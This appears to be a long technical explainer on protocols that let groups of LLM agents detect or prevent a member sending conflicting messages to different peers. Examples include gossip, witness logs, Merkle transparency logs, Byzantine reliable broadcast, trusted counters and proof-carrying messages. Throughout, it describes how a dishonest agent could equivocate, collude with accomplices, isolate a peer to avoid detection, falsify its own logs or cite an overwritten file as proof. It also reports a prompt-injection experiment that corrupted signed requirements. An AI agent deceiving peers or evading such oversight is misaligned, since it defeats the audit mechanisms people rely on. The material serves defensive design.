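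An honest agent can also sign something false because an attacker misled it. In the experiments in *Signed but Not Safe*, an orchestrator turned a user's request into a list of requirements, software signed the list, and the final decision had to satisfy it. When agents changed the list in transit, no decision made with a signed list violated the user's requirements. But when an attacker inserted one line into the orchestrator's input before the signing, the share of decisions that broke a requirement rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% with gpt-oss-20b, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b. In every bad decision under this attack, the list was already wrong when the software signed it.

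## Comparing histories between peers

In the protocol of Laws and colleagues, an auditor finds a hidden fork only if someone asks for an audit. Peers can also look for conflicts themselves during a task through *gossip*, the routine exchange of short summaries.

### What peers exchange

Suppose A numbers the messages meant for the whole group, includes in each one the hash of the previous message, and signs each message's number and hash. After seven messages, B and D each have a signed hash for message 7, and B sends its copy to D. If the two hashes match, all seven messages match, because a difference in any of them would have changed the hash of message 7. If the hashes differ, D has proof that A equivocated.

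One comparison therefore covers the whole history, even if A equivocated long ago. If B has nine messages from A and D has only seven, they compare their hashes for message 7. If the hashes differ, they can find the first conflicting message among 1,000 by binary search, which takes about ten more comparisons. A's private messages belong in separate chains, because otherwise D would find gaps in the numbering that look like omissions.

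The grade of transcript consistency that peers can check depends on what they hash. Peers can test participant consistency by keeping one hash chain per sender. Gegenhuber and colleagues report that a 2009 proposal for encrypted group chats tested only set consistency. When a chat ended, each member sorted all the chat's messages alphabetically and hashed the sorted list, and the members compared hashes. Peers could test total consistency with a single chain in order of arrival, but honest peers would often fail that test because messages from different senders reach them in different orders.

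### The chance of finding one odd version

Suppose A sends one version of a message to 19 of 20 peers and a different version to the last one, D. In every round, each peer starts a comparison with probability 0.1 and picks its partner at random from the other 19. The conflict survives a round only if D starts no comparison and none of the others picks D:

P(no detection) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.1/19)¹⁹ ≈ 0.814

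The peers therefore have about a 19% chance of detecting the conflict in each round, and about a 98% chance (1 − 0.814²⁰) of detecting it within 20 rounds. Detection takes 5.4 rounds on average. In 20 rounds, 20 peers make about 40 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair once would take 190. The chance per round hardly depends on the size of the group. It is still about 19% with 1,000 peers, because D starts comparisons as often as before and the others together pick D about as often.

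Equivocation is hardest to detect when only one peer has a different version. If A splits the group into two halves, the chance of detection rises to 66% per round. If D pays a deposit after three rounds, the peers will have detected a single odd version by then in only 46% of cases.

A few accomplices make little difference. If five of the other 19 peers hide what they know, the chance of detection per round falls from 19% to 14%, and the chance after 20 rounds is still 95%. Isolating D is much more effective. If all of D's connections run through A, A can drop every comparison that involves D. The other 19 peers keep comparing, but their hashes always match, so the chance of detection is zero after any number of rounds.

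D can sometimes tell that it is isolated. In a working network, the chance that D takes part in no comparison for 20 rounds is only about 2%, so going that long without one is a good reason to postpone an irreversible step. But if A supplies D's list of peers and lists only accomplices, D will have plenty of comparisons and they will all match. D needs at least one honest partner that it can reach without going through A or A's accomplices, because the equivocation can be detected only if the two versions are compared.

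### Fixed witnesses in PeerReview

Random gossip leaves it to chance who compares what. In PeerReview, Haeberlen and colleagues instead gave every node a fixed set of *witnesses*, other nodes whose job is to collect evidence about it. Each node keeps one hash-chained log of everything it sends and receives. When A sends B a message, the protocol runs as follows:

1. A records the message in its log and sends it with a signature on the new entry's number and hash. The signature commits A to everything in its log up to that point.
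2. B checks the signature, records the message in its own log and returns a signed acknowledgement. A can now prove that B received the message.
3. B forwards A's signed hash to A's witnesses.
4. From time to time, each witness takes the lowest-numbered and highest-numbered hashes it has from A and asks A for all the entries in between.

If A keeps a single log, its entries form one chain that contains every hash A has signed. If A keeps one log for B and another for D, no such chain exists, and the witness can prove that A cheated without B and D communicating. In one test on an email system, three faulty nodes denied that they held a stored object. The detection system exposed them after their first false answers, even though the node that had stored the object with them left before another node asked for it.

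A may also cover for another node by accepting its messages without forwarding their signed hashes. Witnesses therefore extract from A's log the hashes it received from other nodes and pass them to those nodes' witnesses. If A ignores a witness's request, A becomes a suspect.

A faulty node can escape exposure if all its witnesses are also faulty. Haeberlen and colleagues give a formula for the number of witnesses needed to make this unlikely. If up to a quarter of the nodes may be faulty, and the designers accept a 1% risk that some node has only faulty witnesses, a system of 20 nodes needs six witnesses per node and a system of 1,000 needs nine. Using five witnesses per node raised average traffic in the email system from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. PeerReview also assumes that messages between honest nodes eventually arrive, so it does not protect a peer that A has permanently isolated.

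### Why replay is hard with a language model

Witnesses in PeerReview also replay a node's log through a reference copy of its software to check whether the node behaved correctly. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a server that has ten units of storage and grants eight to one client and five to another. Each grant looks correct to the client that receives it. Gossip about common messages would not reveal that the server granted more storage than it has, because each client receives a separate message, but replaying the complete log would.

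Replay requires the software to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same outputs. Haeberlen and colleagues handle ordinary sources of randomness by recording details such as the seed of a random number generator and the time of each event.

A language model usually chooses each word by sampling from a probability distribution. Its operator could record the random seed, but to reproduce an answer, a witness would also need the same model version and settings, which a provider may change or withdraw. Even then, small rounding differences between machines can change a word, which may change the rest of the answer.

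*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture for investigating incidents involving AI agents. The architecture would record the seed, the sampling settings, a hash of the model version and every tool response. Where exact reproduction fails, investigators would run the replay many times and report a range of uncertainty. If A wrote "failed" and 3 of 100 replays also give "failed", A's answer was unusual, but an honest A could have written it.

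Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by replaying only the code around the model. PeerReview divides a node into a part that witnesses check and an application that they do not. If the model is in the unchecked part, witnesses treat its answers as recorded inputs and check that the code numbered, signed and relayed them correctly. Haeberlen and colleagues also suggest checking logs directly against written rules where they exist.

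### Fork consistency

Gossip and PeerReview both rely on peers to pass on the records they hold. If peers communicate only through a shared board, a dishonest board operator can control what each peer sees. But if each peer signs the history it has seen whenever it posts, the operator will find it hard to keep showing peers different histories.

Mazières and Shasha (2002), in *Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage*, introduced a guarantee called *fork consistency* for files on an untrusted server. In 2004, Li, Krohn and colleagues described a working system that provides it in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*. Under fork consistency, the server can hide one user's change from another, but it must then hide all of each user's later operations from the other, because either user will detect the deception on seeing one.

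In the simplest version of SUNDR, applied to a shared board, an agent downloads the complete history before posting, checks the other agents' signatures and confirms that its own last post is there. It then adds its new post and signs the entire history. Suppose the operator hides B's latest post from D, and D posts next. B and D have now signed histories with different posts in the same position, so neither history is a continuation of the other. If the operator shows D's post to B, B will see that D signed a history without B's post.

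Sending the whole history every time would be far too slow, so in the real system each user signs a hash of their files and a list of counters, one for each user. Suppose B has posted twice and D once, so the list is (B 2, D 1). B posts again and signs (B 3, D 1). D does not see this post, so when D next posts, it signs (B 2, D 2). In an honest history, no user's count falls from one list to the next. Here B's count is higher in the first signed list and D's is higher in the second, so neither list can follow the other in the same history.

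Li and colleagues call this the strongest integrity guarantee possible without a trusted party online. The operator can still discard B's post without detection if B goes offline after posting and D does not know that B was there. To limit how long a fork can last unnoticed, Li and colleagues suggest a trusted "time stamp box" that updates one file every five seconds. Users who see its latest update know that nobody could have separated them for more than five seconds. A group of agents could use a small program for the same purpose, posting a numbered signal to the board at regular intervals.

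Fork consistency helps most when the peers will have to interact again. If B and D each make one purchase and never return to the board, a fork can remain hidden.

### Merkle trees and public logs

A public log gives readers one shared history that they can check without downloading all of it. Certificate Transparency, whose second version is the internet specification RFC 9162, uses such logs to let people inspect the certificates that identify websites. Each log is *append-only*, meaning its operator may add entries but not change or remove them.

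The log stores its entries in a *Merkle tree*. With eight entries, the operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single *root* that depends on every entry. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies an *inclusion proof* of three hashes: those of entry 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. The reader combines them with its own hash of entry 3 and checks that the result equals the root. A log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes per proof.

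A *consistency proof* shows that a later version of the log contains the earlier one unchanged. If the log grows from four entries to eight, the operator supplies the hash of the new group 5–8. The reader combines it with the old root and should get the new root.

The operator regularly signs the current size and root, known together as a *tree head*. If A had to enter its verdicts on suppliers in such a log, B and D could refuse any verdict that came without an inclusion proof. A could still enter both "passed" and "failed" for the same slot, but anyone who read the entries would find both.

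However, a dishonest operator can keep two logs, showing B a tree head for a log with "passed" and D a tree head for a log with "failed". Each log grows correctly, and all the proofs that B and D receive are valid. This form of equivocation is called a *split view*. The size of the log serves as the slot, since two different roots with the same size and the operator's signature prove misconduct. B and D would have to compare tree heads to find out, so the deception would again go undetected if they were isolated from each other.

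Independent *witnesses* can remove the need for that comparison. Each witness stores the last tree head it signed and signs a new one only after a consistency proof shows that the new log extends the old one. Unlike PeerReview's witnesses, it does not examine anyone's behavior. Suppose readers accept a tree head only if at least four of five witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting tree heads would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to be dishonest and sign both.

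Co-signing protects even an isolated peer. D can check the four signatures by itself if it already has the witnesses' public keys. A can still keep D from seeing anything new, but it can no longer show D a separate version of the log without the help of three dishonest witnesses. D should also reject a tree head that is too old, in case A is withholding recent entries.

*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) proposes a log of this type for AI agents, called AGTP-LOG. It would record when a platform creates, suspends, reinstates, deprecates or revokes an agent's identity, but not what agents write to one another. It therefore would not reveal that A sent conflicting verdicts, although it could help peers check which platform vouches for A's identity. Only the platform that runs the log can add entries, so an agent cannot edit its own record, but peers must rely on the platform.

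Hood's text describes co-signing witnesses but leaves their protocol to a future revision. Version 02, published in May 2026, is an individual proposal rather than an adopted standard, and its stated expiry date was November 27, 2026. Its rule for creating an agent's identifier is also circular. The identifier is the hash of the agent's founding document, which must include a receipt from the log, but the log can issue that receipt only for an entry that already contains the identifier. To fix this, Hood would have to leave the receipt out of the hash or change the order of the steps.

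### What hashes reveal

Public logs and witnesses expose messages to parties that may have no right to read them. Sharing hashes instead helps because an outsider can compare two hashes without seeing the texts. If A signs each message's slot and hash, a witness with two different signed hashes for one slot can prove that A broke the rule of one message per slot. Someone still has to read the messages to decide whether they conflict or only differ in wording. To allow this, B can disclose the text it received, and anyone can confirm that it matches the hash A signed.

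A hash does not hide a short message. If a verdict can only be "passed" or "failed", an outsider can hash both words and see which result matches. The same method works for prices, dates and names, because a computer can try millions of candidates quickly. Merkle trees have this weakness too. The inclusion proof for entry 3 contains the hash of entry 4, so a reader allowed to see only entry 3 could guess entry 4.

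To prevent this, A adds a *salt*, a long random number, to the message before hashing it. A sends the salt to the recipients with the text but does not publish it. An outsider who guesses "failed" cannot test the guess without also guessing the salt, and a 128-bit salt has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

A must give every recipient of a message the same salt. With different salts, B and D would get different hashes from identical texts, and A would seem to have equivocated. A's software should therefore save the salt and reuse it when resending the message. A salt does not hide how many messages A sent or when.

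### Gossip between a user's devices

*VCT* uses gossip to find the conflicting account records described earlier, in which an LLM service shows one user's devices different histories. The service is in the same position as A, but the devices belong to one person and share that person's secret key, so this is not a protocol for agents that distrust one another.

Before comparing histories, all devices fetch the latest state from the server and pause their conversations. They then exchange the Merkle root of the account's history, signed by the user and the server, over an encrypted channel. If the signatures are valid and the roots match, the devices have the same history. If the roots differ, the devices keep both signed records as evidence of a fork.

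The pause is necessary because the root changes with every new message. For the same reason, the procedure that *VCT* gives outside verifiers is too weak, since it requires only two validly signed records with different roots. An honest server signs a new root after each update, so a dishonest user could present Monday's and Tuesday's records as a fork. The verifier also needs to establish that neither state developed from the other.

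*VCT* adds a check against a server that withholds an entry and delivers it later. Suppose the user's laptop asks for updates at 10:05 and receives a state that the user's key signed at 9:50. If the server later delivers an entry dated 10:00, that entry should have been in the earlier reply, so the laptop rejects it. Agents could use the same rule against a peer that delays messages, if they can trust the dates.

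### Recording outside the agents

Gossip can only uncover messages that some honest party still has. Sardianos and colleagues would have separate software do the recording, since an agent that expects an investigation may falsify its own log. Their design captures five kinds of event:

- calls to a model,
- calls to a tool,
- messages between agents,
- writes to memory,
- delegations of work.

The recorders number the entries on each channel, chain them by hash and continuously publish the roots to a transparency log. If entry 8 arrives directly after entry 6, the system raises an alarm at once. If a recorder drops the last entry on a channel, the system raises no alarm until another entry arrives, so regular signals like those of the time stamp box would be useful here too.

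The numbering reveals missing records, but not equivocation. A could send "passed" to B and "failed" to D as entry 7 on two separate channels, and both sequences would be complete. But the recorder would hold both messages, and a program could compare them if they carried a shared slot. B and D would then not need to compare the messages themselves, and the program would catch A even if D were isolated.

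This depends on the recorder, and Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nothing within one organization can defeat a recorder that colludes with the agents. They propose that several organizations keep records, so that a false entry in one organization's records conflicts with an entry in another's. If A's company recorded that A sent "passed" to D, while D's company recorded that D received "failed" from A, the mismatch would at least reveal a problem. The design also does not cover channels that the recorders cannot access. To make these gaps visible, operators would publish a signed list of known channels before the system starts, including those they cannot record.

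### Remedies for group chats, and the limits of MLS

Gegenhuber and colleagues looked for remedies that WhatsApp and Signal could add without redesigning their encryption. They propose that members accept group messages only if the server broadcast them to everyone, and that apps reject individual copies nobody asked for. If a member cannot decrypt a message and requests it again, the server would announce the request to the whole group.

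A resent copy could still differ from the original. Gegenhuber and colleagues considered broadcasting it to everyone for comparison, but members who could not decrypt the new copy would have to request it again, possibly without end. They recommend instead that the app mark the message as possibly different for other members and count such failures for each participant, which would reveal senders whose messages often need resending.

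These rules guarantee set consistency as long as every member can decrypt every message and the server delivers messages honestly. Signal's server would be harder to adapt because it does not know who belongs to a group. The server could attach a hash of the recipient list to each message, and each member's app could check that hash against the group's membership. The number of false warnings is uncertain. Gegenhuber and colleagues saw no decryption failures in a short test of normal use, but say only a large experiment could establish the real rate.

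An agent group with a trusted relay could adopt similar rules. The relay would send the same copy of A's verdict to B, C and D, whose software would flag any verdict that arrived over a direct connection.

Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an internet standard for encrypted group messaging, lets members detect disagreement about changes to the group itself, such as who belongs to it and which keys it uses. Each member keeps a running hash of those changes. The "transcript consistency" guarantee in the MLS documents covers only these changes, and MLS by design leaves the consistency of ordinary messages to the application. If B, C and D used MLS, they could agree on who is in the group and therefore on whom to compare notes with. To find out whether A had told them all the same thing about supplier X, they would still have to add a hash chain for A's messages and compare it themselves.

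## Making every peer receive the same message

Comparing histories can show B and D that A sent them different verdicts, but by then both may have paid a deposit. To prevent this, their software must hold A's message when it arrives and check with the other peers. It *accepts* the message, and shows it to the model, only once no honest peer can accept a different version.

*Reliable broadcast* is the standard way to do this. Clement and colleagues' definition comes down to three guarantees:

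- If the sender is honest, every honest agent eventually accepts the message it sent.
- If one honest agent accepts a message, all honest agents eventually accept the same one.
- An honest agent accepts at most one message per slot.

*Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* (2024) explains that a Byzantine sender can then only deliver the same message to all honest agents or deliver nothing to any of them.

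### Bracha's protocol

Bracha's version, from *Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement Protocols* (1987), is the classic one. It works without signatures and without any limit on message delays, provided that agents know who sent each message and that the group has at least 3f + 1 members. *Order Fairness Evaluation of DAG-based ledgers* (2025) gives the thresholds in the following steps:

1. *Send.* A sends its message to every agent.
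2. *Echo.* Each agent sends everyone a copy of the message it received from A.
3. *Ready.* An agent sends everyone a "ready" for a version once it has echoes of that version from more than (n + f)/2 agents, or readies for it from f + 1 agents.
4. *Accept.* An agent accepts a version once it has readies for it from 2f + 1 agents.

An agent echoes only the first message it receives from A for a given slot. *Atomic Read/Write Memory in Signature-free Byzantine Asynchronous Message-passing Systems* (2016) implements this rule by numbering A's messages and having each agent discard a second one with the same number.

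Two versions of a message cannot both collect echoes from more than (n + f)/2 agents. Any two sets of that size have more than f members in common, so at least one honest agent belongs to both, and an honest agent echoes only one version.

The ready thresholds ensure that if one honest agent accepts a message, every other honest agent eventually accepts it too. Of the 2f + 1 readies the first agent received, at least f + 1 came from honest agents, which sent them to everyone. Every other honest agent will therefore receive at least f + 1 readies, send its own, and eventually have enough to accept.

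Honest agents must also be able to reach the echo threshold on their own, because Byzantine agents may stay silent. There are at least n − f honest agents, and n − f exceeds (n + f)/2 exactly when n > 3f.

### The supplier example with four agents

With n = 4 and f = 1, an agent needs three echoes or two readies to send a ready, and three readies to accept. Suppose A is Byzantine and sends "passed" to B and C but "failed" to D. B and C echo "passed", and D echoes "failed". A can echo anything, including different values to different peers.

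| Version | Echoes from honest agents | Most echoes possible with A's help | Echoes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Passed" | 2 (B and C) | 3 | 3 |
| "Failed" | 1 (D) | 2 | 3 |

"Failed" can never collect three echoes. It cannot collect two readies either, because only A would send a ready for it. So no honest agent, including D, will accept "failed".

A controls whether B, C and D accept "passed". Suppose A echoes "passed" to B and then stops. B has three echoes and sends a ready, but C and D have only two echoes and one ready each, so nobody accepts. If A also sends C a ready, C has two readies and sends its own. D then has readies from B and C, so it sends one too. B, C and D now each have at least three readies and accept "passed", even though A told D "failed".

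A can't stop this process with only B accepting. To accept, B needs three readies, at least two of them from honest agents, and C and D will receive those two as well.

If A sends a different verdict to each peer, no verdict can get more than two echoes, so nobody accepts one. If A is honest and D is the Byzantine member, A, B and C together send three echoes and three ready messages for "passed" without D.

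Three agents could not do this. The formula would require echoes from all three, so C could block an honest A's message by staying silent. With a threshold of two, A could send "passed" to B and "failed" to C, then echo the same values to them, so that each version would have two echoes.

As with the relay method of Lamport and colleagues, B and C cannot tell whether D lied or A equivocated. If A must sign its original message and the echoes include that signature, the exchange also produces proof of equivocation.

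Reliable broadcast also does not guarantee that peers receive messages from different senders in the same order. In the earlier example, where B and C read E's "approved" as support for different suppliers, B and C could still have disagreed even if every message had gone through Bracha's protocol.

### When nobody accepts

If A is silent, or splits its versions so evenly that none can win, B, C and D wait because they cannot distinguish this from a slow network. Clement and colleagues point out that no protocol can guarantee an outcome here when the sender is faulty and delays have no limit. They trace this to a well-known proof that processes in such a network cannot be sure of reaching consensus if even one of them may crash.

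A timeout can bring the split back. Suppose B gives up after ten minutes and orders from Y. If its incoming messages were just slow, C and D may already have accepted "passed" and ordered from X. An agent can safely stop waiting on its own only if its next action is compatible with the others accepting. B would usually be safe postponing the order or asking a person, but not buying elsewhere.

### Messages and model calls

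*Interactive Consistency in practical, mostly-asynchronous systems* (2014) gives the message count for Bracha's protocol as 2n² + n, including messages that agents send to themselves. For four agents, that is 36 messages, or 27 without those sent to self. Lamport and colleagues' relay method uses nine messages for four agents, but for seven agents with f = 2 it uses 156, compared with 90 for Bracha's protocol, excluding messages to self.

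Every echo carries the full text, so the total data sent grows with n² times the length of the message. According to *Amortized Asynchronous Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Optimal Resilience* (2026), any deterministic protocol for reliable broadcast needs on the order of n² messages in the worst case, so a better deterministic design can reduce the data sent but not the quadratic growth in the number of messages.

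The protocol adds little overhead for LLM agents, because A's model writes the verdict once and ordinary code sends all the messages, so the echoes and readies require no model calls. If the verdict is a 30-kilobyte report, all 27 messages together come to about 0.8 megabytes. The code must copy the text exactly. If each agent's model paraphrased what it had received, the group could end up with four versions that have one echo each, and no agent would accept any of them.

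Relaying messages without involving the model also makes the limit on f easier to meet. An attacker who takes over B's model by prompt injection has not changed the code that echoes A's messages, as long as the model cannot modify or bypass it. B's own messages are then suspect, but B still counts as an honest relay for A's.

When every agent follows the protocol, the group can skip the ready step. *Optimistic Reliable Broadcast in Three Steps* (2026) describes a variant of Bracha's protocol in which an agent may accept as soon as it has matching echoes from all but b of the agents other than the sender. The designers choose b, a small number of faults. With b = 0 in the supplier group, B accepts when the echoes from B, C and D match. This takes two steps instead of three, and the ready step remains as a fallback.

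Designers of LLM systems have begun to use reliable broadcast. For example, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) use it in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* to give every agent in a committee the same set of proposals before the committee compares the proposals' meanings.

### Signatures and deadlines

If agents sign their messages and delays have a known limit, the group no longer needs 3f + 1 members and no longer waits indefinitely when an agent stays silent. *Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1983) gives the standard protocol, which has f + 1 rounds, each long enough for a message between honest agents to arrive.

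In round 1, A signs its message and sends it to everyone. An agent that receives a new version adds its own signature and forwards the result to everyone in the next round. The method relies on a rule from *Dolev Strong Broadcast Protocol* that a message counts in round k only if it carries k signatures from different agents, starting with A's. At the end, an agent that holds exactly one version accepts it. An agent that holds none, or more than one, uses a default such as "no result".

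The supplier group needs two rounds for f = 1:

- *A equivocates.* B and C forward the signed "passed" and D forwards the signed "failed". All three end up with both versions, choose "no result", and have proof against A.
- *A leaves D out.* B and C forward "passed" to D, and all three accept it.
- *A sends nothing.* When round 2 ends, all three choose "no result" together.

The number of rounds has to grow with f because an accomplice can release a conflicting version late. Suppose A and C are both Byzantine, so f = 2. In round 1, A sends "passed" to B and D. In round 2, C shows D a "failed" signed by A and C. If the protocol ended there, B would accept "passed" and D would choose "no result". In round 3, D forwards "failed" to B, so both choose "no result". C gains nothing by waiting until round 3, because the message would then need a third signature from an honest agent, which forwards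 everything it signs to everyone.

Dolev and Strong proved in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* that no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds. The paper also introduced the first methods whose number of messages does not grow exponentially. Later, in 1983, they reported an algorithm that needs a number of messages proportional to n times f.

*Dolev-Strong* (2019), a post on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts, states the theorem for any number of Byzantine agents below n, provided the agents work in step and know each other's public keys. The first condition is the weak point, because if the connection between D and the other two fails for longer than the protocol allows, B and C finish with only "passed" and D finishes with only "failed". They will have proof of A's equivocation once the connection recovers, but they may have acted by then.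 *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* states more generally that signed protocols can tolerate any number of faults only if message delays and processor speeds both have known limits.

The group can set a deadline for A's verdict, say noon, and start round 1 then. The rounds can be short even if A's model is slow, because they involve only code and the network. If the model is still writing at noon, the group records "no result" and A can try again in a new slot.

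### Devices that sign only once per slot

The protocols so far let A produce two versions but prevent the peers from accepting both. Chun and colleagues tried to keep A from producing two versions. Their Attested Append-Only Memory (A2M) is a small trusted component inside A's machine that holds numbered logs. A can add entries but never replace them, and the component signs a statement of each entry's contents.

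Suppose the group decides that A's verdict on supplier X belongs in entry 7, and that nobody will accept a verdict without a signed statement of what that entry contains. A records "passed" and can show B the signed statement. A cannot get a signed statement that entry 7 contains "failed", so "passed" is the only verdict D will accept from A, even if B and D never talk to each other.

A reader can also include a fresh random number in its request. The component repeats the number in its signed reply, so A cannot reuse an old reply. Chun and colleagues give the example of a server that hid one client's latest request from a second client. The second client could have asked for the last entry in this way and found that the history it had received was too short.

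*TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) reduced the component to little more than a counter and a secret key. A gives the device the hash of a message and a new, higher counter value. The device signs both together with the old value, then advances the counter to the new one. If the counter is at 6, A can bind "passed" to 7. If A later tries to bind "failed", it can only use 8 or higher, and D will refuse the message because it expects 7.

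The device can also report its current value without raising it. If D has received no verdict, it can send A's device a random number and request that value. A value of 6 means A had not yet issued verdict 7, while 7 means A has issued it but D has not received it. A may refuse to pass on the request, but that gives D a reason for suspicion.

Peers have to agree in advance on what the counter means. Levin and colleagues give an example from the file-sharing system BitTorrent, where a peer should confirm each piece of a file it receives. Mallory gets one piece from Alice and states, at value 1, that she holds it. She then gets one piece each from Bob and Charlie and tells both, at value 2, that she holds those two. She has hidden Alice's piece without using any value twice. Requiring each statement to name the latest piece as well prevents this by forcing her to use a new value every time.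 Similarly, if A could choose the counter value for its verdict on X, it could tell B "passed" at value 7 and D "failed" at value 8.

If an honest agent's machine crashed after the counter moved but before the agent saved the signed statement, the agent could not show that statement to its peers, and they might conclude that it was hiding something. The device therefore keeps its last few statements so that the agent can retrieve them.

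How far peers can trust such a component depends on who might attack it. Chun and colleagues distinguish an owner who means well but whose software an attacker has taken over from an owner who cheats. They describe five places for the log:

- a separate service that a trusted provider runs,
- a protected module within the same system,
- a virtual machine of its own,
- the software that manages the virtual machines,
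- dedicated hardware.

All five can withstand an attack on the application, including a prompt injection that takes over A's model. Only the separate service and the hardware protect against a dishonest owner. With the hardware, peers must trust the manufacturer and tie A to one device, since an owner with two devices could otherwise run two counters.

The protection adds little delay by the standards of LLM agents. In 2009, TrInc took about 230 milliseconds on an ordinary smartcard to produce a statement that anyone could check. Chun and colleagues used their log in a system of replicated file servers, which raised the share of faulty machines the system could tolerate from under a third to under a half and slowed it by about 4%.

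### Why one version per slot is not enough

These results suggested that ruling out equivocation allows smaller groups, but Clement and colleagues proved that this is not enough when message delays have no limit. Peers also need *transferable* proof of who wrote a message, such as a digital signature, which C can check for itself when B passes the message on.

Suppose A, B and C have devices that prevent equivocation, but no transferable proof. A's messages to C are very slow, and B tells C that A's verdict was "failed". C has to consider two cases:

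- *B is honest.* A sent "failed", B accepted it, and A then crashed. C must accept "failed" too, or honest agents would disagree.
- *B is lying.* A is honest and sent "passed".

C sees the same messages in both cases, so it accepts "failed" each time. In the second case, A has accepted its own "passed", so two honest agents, A and C, hold different verdicts. This can happen without any agent equivocating, because B can tell A and C the same lie.

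Signatures without the devices fail for another reason. Suppose A signs "passed" for B and "failed" for C while messages between B and C are slow. B and C must each be able to decide without hearing from the other, which may have crashed, so B accepts "passed" and C accepts "failed". Comparing the two signed messages later will prove that A equivocated, but by then both agents will have accepted.

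Either tool alone therefore still requires 3f + 1 agents. With both, Clement and colleagues can turn any protocol that tolerates f crashes into one that tolerates f Byzantine agents in a group of the same size, so consensus takes 2f + 1 agents. Reliable broadcast also becomes very simple. An agent that receives A's message with a valid statement from A's device can forward it to everyone and accept it, because no other version exists for that slot and anyone can check the message.

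Clement and colleagues call their general conversion impractical. It attaches to each message the signed inputs that led to it, and recipients replay the sender's program to check the output. A language model's answers would be hard to replay, but forwarding a finished text does not require replay.

The result is compatible with Jaffe and colleagues, who say that a global broadcast channel makes n > 2f sufficient. Such a channel also delivers A's message to C, whereas a device that prevents equivocation leaves C dependent on B whenever A's own message is late.

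### Proof-Carrying Messages

*PCM*, from October 2026, also puts signing beyond the agent's control, but its protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages, is meant to show that the events an agent reports really happened. A separate *attesting signer* holds all the keys and records the agent's tool calls in a log that the agent cannot write to. The signer should run under another account or on another machine. When the agent sends a message, the signer signs it in the agent's name, and the agent attaches the log records that support its claims.

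The first version covers four kinds of claim: that a particular test command succeeded, that a named person approved an action, that the agent reached a certain internet host, and that it wrote a file with certain contents. The receiver's software marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim counts as proven only if a party other than the agent, such as a separate program that ran the tests, wrote the supporting record. If the only support is the agent's own report, the claim stays unproven, as it did in all 72 such cases tested. Receivers are supposed to treat an unproven claim as only the sender's word.

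In the same tests, 76 of 78 properly supported honest claims came out as proven. The other two concerned web requests that reached the host but got a "not found" reply, which the log recorded as a failure. A message with one claim was about 4 to 6 kilobytes. A receiver could check it in about a millisecond, but the sender had to wait about a second for the log to catch up.

None of this stops A from sending different messages to different peers. Each message names a single receiver, and the signer gives each one a new identifier, a timestamp and a random number. The signer checks that A is not posing as another agent but does not examine A's claims, and the protocol does not limit A to one message per slot. A can therefore get valid signatures on both a "passed" message to B and a "failed" message to D.

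The evidence requirement makes some conflicts harder to create because an agent cannot prove a claim about an event that never happened. But two conflicting claims can both rest on real events. Suppose A stores its verdict in a file. A writes "passed" and sends B proof of it, then overwrites the file with "failed" and sends D proof of that. Both writes took place, so both claims are proven. Five of the ten lies that got through in the tests relied on a file that the agent had since overwritten. *PCM* proposes that a later version attach every log record between the claimed event and the signing of the message. That would stop A from citing an old file as current, but the message to B would still pass because it was up to date when the signer signed it.

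*PCM* recommends that the signer log the hash, identifier and receiver of every message it signs. An auditor could then learn from the log that A had written to both B and D, even if D never came forward. The log does not contain the arguments of the messages, so the auditor would still have to get the texts from B and D to see whether they conflict. Outside witnesses can co-sign the state of the log, but they do not co-sign messages.

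A signer of this kind could also prevent equivocation by adopting A2M's rule and refusing to sign a second text for a slot it had already used. Each message would need a field for the slot and a list of all recipients. Peers would then have to trust the signer as they would otherwise trust a hardware device.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods when A sends one verdict to B, C and D, with f = 1. The message counts exclude messages an agent sends to itself and any traffic between an agent and its own device or signer.

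| Method | What peers must trust | Messages | Delay | If A stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracha's reliable broadcast | That fewer than a third of the agents are Byzantine | 27 | Three message steps, with no time limit | Nobody accepts, and the wait has no fixed end |
| Dolev–Strong | The signing keys and the limit on delays | 9 | Two full rounds | All choose "no result" at the deadline |
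| Trusted log or counter, with signatures and forwarding | The maker or operator of the trusted component | 9 | One or two message steps, plus the time to sign | Nobody accepts, but a reply from the component shows whether A has used the slot |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | The signer and the programs that record events | 3 | One message step, plus about a second for evidence | Peers learn nothing |

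Only the first three prevent a split, and the choice among them depends mainly on which assumption the group can defend. Four companies that each run one agent may find it plausible that at most one of them will cheat, and Bracha's protocol needs no other assumption. If one company runs two of the four agents and cheats, f is 2 and the protocol's guarantee no longer holds. Dolev–Strong would still work for that group, given a dependable network and a third round. A single operator whose main worry is prompt injection has no reason to cheat, so it can put a trusted log next to each model.

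Proof-Carrying Messages can be combined with any of the three approaches, because reliable broadcast makes B, C and D accept the same verdict but doesn't ensure that the verdict is true. The group could broadcast A's verdict together with its evidence if the message format allowed several receivers. Each peer would then check the same claim against the same records before ordering the pumps.

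## LLM groups that tolerate dishonest members

Some designers of LLM groups care more about whether the group reaches a good answer than about whether every member receives the same one. They expect some members to give bad answers and don't try to identify those members. If B and D can each recognize and ignore a bad answer, it may matter less whether A sent them both the same answer.

### Trusting the most confident agent

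*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes CP-WBFT, a method that gives more weight to more confident agents. Every answer gets a confidence between 0 and 1, which comes either from asking the model how sure it is or from a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether the answer is right. An agent adopts a neighbor's answer if that answer has a higher confidence than its own. The group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. In one of the paper's examples, six agents answer 18 with a confidence of 0.005 and one answers 6 with a confidence of 0.656, so the group answers 6.

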